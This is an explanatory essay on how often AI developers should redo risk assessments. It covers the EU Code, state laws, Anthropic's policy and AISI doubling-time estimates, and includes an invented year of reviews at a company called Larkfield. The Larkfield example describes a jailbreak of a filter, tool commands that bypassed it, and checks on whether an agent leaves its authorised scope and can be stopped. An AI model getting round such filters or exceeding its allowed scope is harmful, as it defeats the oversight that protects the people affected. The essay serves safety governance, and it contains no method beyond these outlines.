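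The lapse matters only if it changes what Larkfield may do. Suppose that, until it has new results, Larkfield may count only the monitoring team in its risk estimate, and that the team stops half of the attempts by itself. The estimate would rise from 0.4 to 2 break-ins a year (80 × 0.05 × 0.5), four times the limit. Larkfield would then have to restrict sales until it had fixed and retested the filter, which would give it a strong reason to do so quickly.

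A change rarely invalidates a whole assessment. The jailbreak doesn't affect the agent's measured skill at breaking into networks or the finding that the team works at weekends. The EU Code also doesn't require companies to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate.

The hard part is deciding which changes to a model are large enough to require a new review. Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed threshold for this, whereas financial auditors have established ones. Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but the law doesn't define the word, according to Mondaq. A standard could set a numerical threshold, such as a 10 per cent rise in any tested success rate since the last full review. Counting the total rise, rather than the rise from each update, would allow several small updates to trigger a review together.

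The EU Code gives examples of what triggers a review instead of setting a number. A company must update its report on a model if the model gets new tools or more computing power while running, if customers start using it very differently, or if better testing methods cast doubt on the old results. An incident or near miss with a similar model can also trigger a review, even if it happened at another company. If the company itself makes a material change, it must finish the full assessment before customers get the new version. For other changes, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

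### How fast a safety margin runs out

If a measure of capability doubles every D months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives recent values of the doubling time D. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two models released after that exceeded both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

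| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

If a developer can tolerate growth by a factor of m, the same formula gives a safety margin that lasts D × log₂(m) months. If D is 4 months, a twofold margin lasts 4 months and a threefold margin lasts 6.3 months. A developer that reviews once a year would need an eightfold margin.

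An error in D matters as much as the size of the margin. A developer relying on AISI's November estimate would have expected a twofold margin to last 8 months, but on the February estimate it would last 4.7 months.

Larkfield's estimate of 0.4 break-ins a year is below the limit of 0.5 by a factor of only 1.25. If the risk grew as fast as task length, it would reach the limit in 1.3 months. Larkfield would have to review monthly, build a larger margin or stop changing the product.

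But the trend comes from a series of new models, so a developer that keeps selling exactly the same system can review its capability less often. The developer still has to watch for better harnesses and new jailbreaks. Some improvements also come without a new model name, as AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview showed.

Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. Its estimates for long tasks are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

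Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't be proportional to harm. A model might go from four-hour to eight-hour tasks without any extra danger if criminals are stuck on a step that the model can't help with. A small improvement might make it much more dangerous if it can then finish the last step of an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment. The formula is therefore most useful for rejecting intervals that are clearly too long, and it can't show that a short interval is safe.

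### The intervals that developers must follow

Most of the fixed intervals are between three months and a year:

| Rule | What the developer reviews | Longest regular interval | Growth if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The report on each of its most capable models | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| EU Code | The safety framework | 12 months | 8 times |
| Anthropic's policy | The risks of all its public models and some internal ones | 6 months | 2.8 times |
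| California SB 53 | The safety framework | 12 months | 8 times |
| New York RAISE Act | The safety framework | 12 months | 8 times |
| Illinois SB 315 | The safety framework, and an outside audit | 12 months | 8 times |

California's act took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Illinois's yearly duties begin in 2028.

The state intervals mainly apply to the framework, a set of rules that needn't change whenever a model does, so they are less dangerous than they look next to the doubling time. All three states also require transparency reports on models. California's act further requires large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could therefore choose a longer interval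 if it can defend it as reasonable.

The states also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California normally allows 15 days. These deadlines get information to officials quickly, but they apply to reporting an incident, not to reassessing the risk.

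Under the EU Code, a serious incident can require a company to redo its risk assessment. The company must also review its framework every year to check whether it followed its own rules and whether those rules will suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. The review must happen sooner if, for example, a safeguard is becoming much less effective.

The Code has three exceptions to its six-month rule. A company needn't update the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged, if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or if a more capable model will go on sale in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work, but if the launch is delayed, the AI Office would have an old report on a model that people are still using. The company should therefore have to file the update once the month is over.

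Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic published the first report under the current policy in February 2026 and the next in August, about the longest interval allowed. METR also began its two assessments of 2026 about six months apart. Each Anthropic report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next report, readers could be relying on facts seven months old. That is long enough for 3.4-fold growth.

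To fill that gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Staff may already be using the model by then. The August report has a section on reviews before internal deployment. These reviews matter more here than the public analysis because they can stop staff from using the model.

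Standards also become outdated. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. At the faster doubling time, task length would grow 64-fold in two years. The Code can stay relevant through such growth more easily than a fixed test could, because it lets each company define its own tiers and safeguards.

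### Why nuclear plants wait ten years

Nuclear operators in many countries conduct a periodic safety review about every ten years, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends. They examine the plant's design, the condition of its equipment, ageing, possible accidents, staffing and emergency plans, and assess how these affect one another. They also compare old plants with current safety standards.

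Reviewing a nuclear plant's safety every ten years is reasonable because the plant changes slowly. A reactor does not gain new abilities between inspections, and engineers can measure how fast its metal becomes brittle. If a measure of its risk grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be about 22 per cent higher after a decade, whereas a quantity that doubled every four months would double 30 times and be about a billion times larger.

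The long interval also depends on constant checks between reviews. Operators test equipment, inspectors visit, and important modifications need approval in advance. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European regulators ordered stress tests of their reactors within months instead of waiting for the next scheduled reviews. The ten-year review mainly catches problems that these separate checks can miss, such as a safety system weakened by the combined effect of many approved changes.

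AI developers need that kind of broad review too, because small updates also add up. A yearly review might be enough for a company's organisation and safety culture, as long as more frequent checks cover its models and safeguards.

### One year at Larkfield

The following year of reviews is invented. Larkfield still has a limit of 0.5 serious break-ins a year and does a full review every January and July.

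| Month | Reason for the review | Attempts a year | Success rate | Share stopped | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fixed date | 80 | 5% | 90% | 0.40 |
| March | New tool | 80 | 6% | 90% | 0.48 |
| May | Incident | 80 | 6% | 80% | 0.96 |
| July | Fixed date | 80 | 8% | 90% | 0.64 |
| September | Better safeguards | 80 | 8% | 93% | 0.45 |

In January, testers measure the agent's success rate on the practice network, attack the filter, time the monitoring team and run a shutdown drill. Larkfield's chief risk officer signs the estimate and the chief executive signs the decision to keep selling. The risk officer does not run research or products. The EU Code recommends this separation, because a product manager who assessed the risk would be judging their own launch.

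Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. If their case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report, which makes it harder for the two executives to excuse a risk by citing competitors' models.

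In March, Larkfield wants to let the agent log in to customers' servers. The testers repeat the practice attacks with the new tool and check whether having it leads the agent to leave its authorised scope. They don't repeat the review of weekend staffing, because the tool doesn't affect it. They reuse January's result for the filter because the filter hasn't changed. The estimate is just below the limit, so Larkfield releases the tool.

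Eight weeks later, a clinic reports a break-in, and Larkfield's logs link it to one of its customers. At the estimated rate of 0.48 break-ins a year, there is about a 7 per cent chance of at least one in eight weeks, so the incident alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But the investigators find that commands sent through the new tool bypassed the filter. About a quarter of attempts used the tool, and only the monitoring team could stop these. It stopped half of them, so the overall share stopped was 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. Nobody had noticed that the March result for the filter lapsed when customers got a way around it.

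Larkfield switches off the tool the same day, which returns the estimate to 0.4. It also puts the unresolved findings in a register:

| Finding | Owner | Due | Restriction until then | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter doesn't see the tool's commands | Head of engineering | 15 June | Tool stays off | An outside firm sends 60 harmful requests through the tool and the filter stops at least 57 |
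| No alarm sounds when requests bypass the filter | Head of monitoring | 15 June | Staff compare the request and filter logs daily | A planted gap sets off an alarm within an hour |
| Testers reused an old result after a new tool | Chief risk officer | 30 June | No new tools | A written rule, and a trial of it on a past release |

The owner of a finding can't close it, because someone else has to verify the evidence that it was fixed. If a finding is still open at its deadline, the restriction stays and the finding goes to the board. Without these rules, a company could carry the same weakness from one review to the next and truthfully report each time that work was under way.

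Larkfield closes all three findings by the end of June and turns the tool back on. In July, the testers use a better harness, and the same agent succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts. Larkfield had not changed the agent, so no event would have triggered this review. The company suspends its riskiest group of customers, which cuts attempts to 60 a year and the estimate to 0.48. It readmits them in September, once improved safeguards stop 93 per cent of attempts.

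In November, Larkfield finishes a new model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The current safeguards would allow 1.1 break-ins a year, so Larkfield can't release it to customers yet. Before the company's own engineers can use it, a separate review covers theft of the weights, how the agent behaves without the filter, and whether the company can stop the agent. In December, an outside auditor picks closed findings from the register at random and repeats the tests that closed them.

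### How real developers track unfinished work

Parts of this system already exist. If a company that follows the EU Code finds that it has broken its framework, or might break it, it must write a plan to correct this. Anthropic's policy requires quarterly reports to the board on suspected violations. It also calls for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that each risk report appeared on time but would not judge whether its conclusions were right.

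Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public example of a company tracking its safety goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, by 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September.

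The entry contains a date, a test and an outcome, so readers can tell whether the company was late. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success. The Roadmap also sets no consequence for missing a goal, unlike Larkfield's register, where the tool stays off until the fix has passed.

### The price of frequent reviews

Reviewing models more often can make each review worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. One round in 2024 finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for eliciting the models' abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

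The argument for less frequent reviews is sound, even though companies have an obvious interest in fewer deadlines. If capability doubles every four months, a rushed test that understates it by a factor of two is as misleading as an accurate test that is four months old. Reviews also take time from the people who build safeguards, and a six-monthly report on an unchanged system may add no new information.

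A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a full review costs F, that λ harmful changes a year go unnoticed until the next review, and that each adds expected harm of H a year while it lasts. With T years between reviews, an unnoticed change lasts T/2 years on average. The yearly cost is then

F/T + λ × H × T/2

which is lowest when T = √(2F / (λH)).

If a review costs $1 million and two changes a year go unnoticed until the next review, each adding $8 million of harm a year, the best interval between reviews is about four months. If event triggers and indicators catch three-quarters of those changes immediately, the best interval is eight and a half months. Larkfield can therefore review less often if it gets better at noticing changes, and it can use the money it saves to pay for the monitoring.

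The result depends on H, which nobody can estimate well for a catastrophe. If H were $800 million instead of $8 million, the best interval would fall from four months to 13 days, which is too short to do a full review well. Larkfield would then have to withhold every change from customers until it passed its tests, and rely on automatic monitoring to detect dangers that arise without a change.
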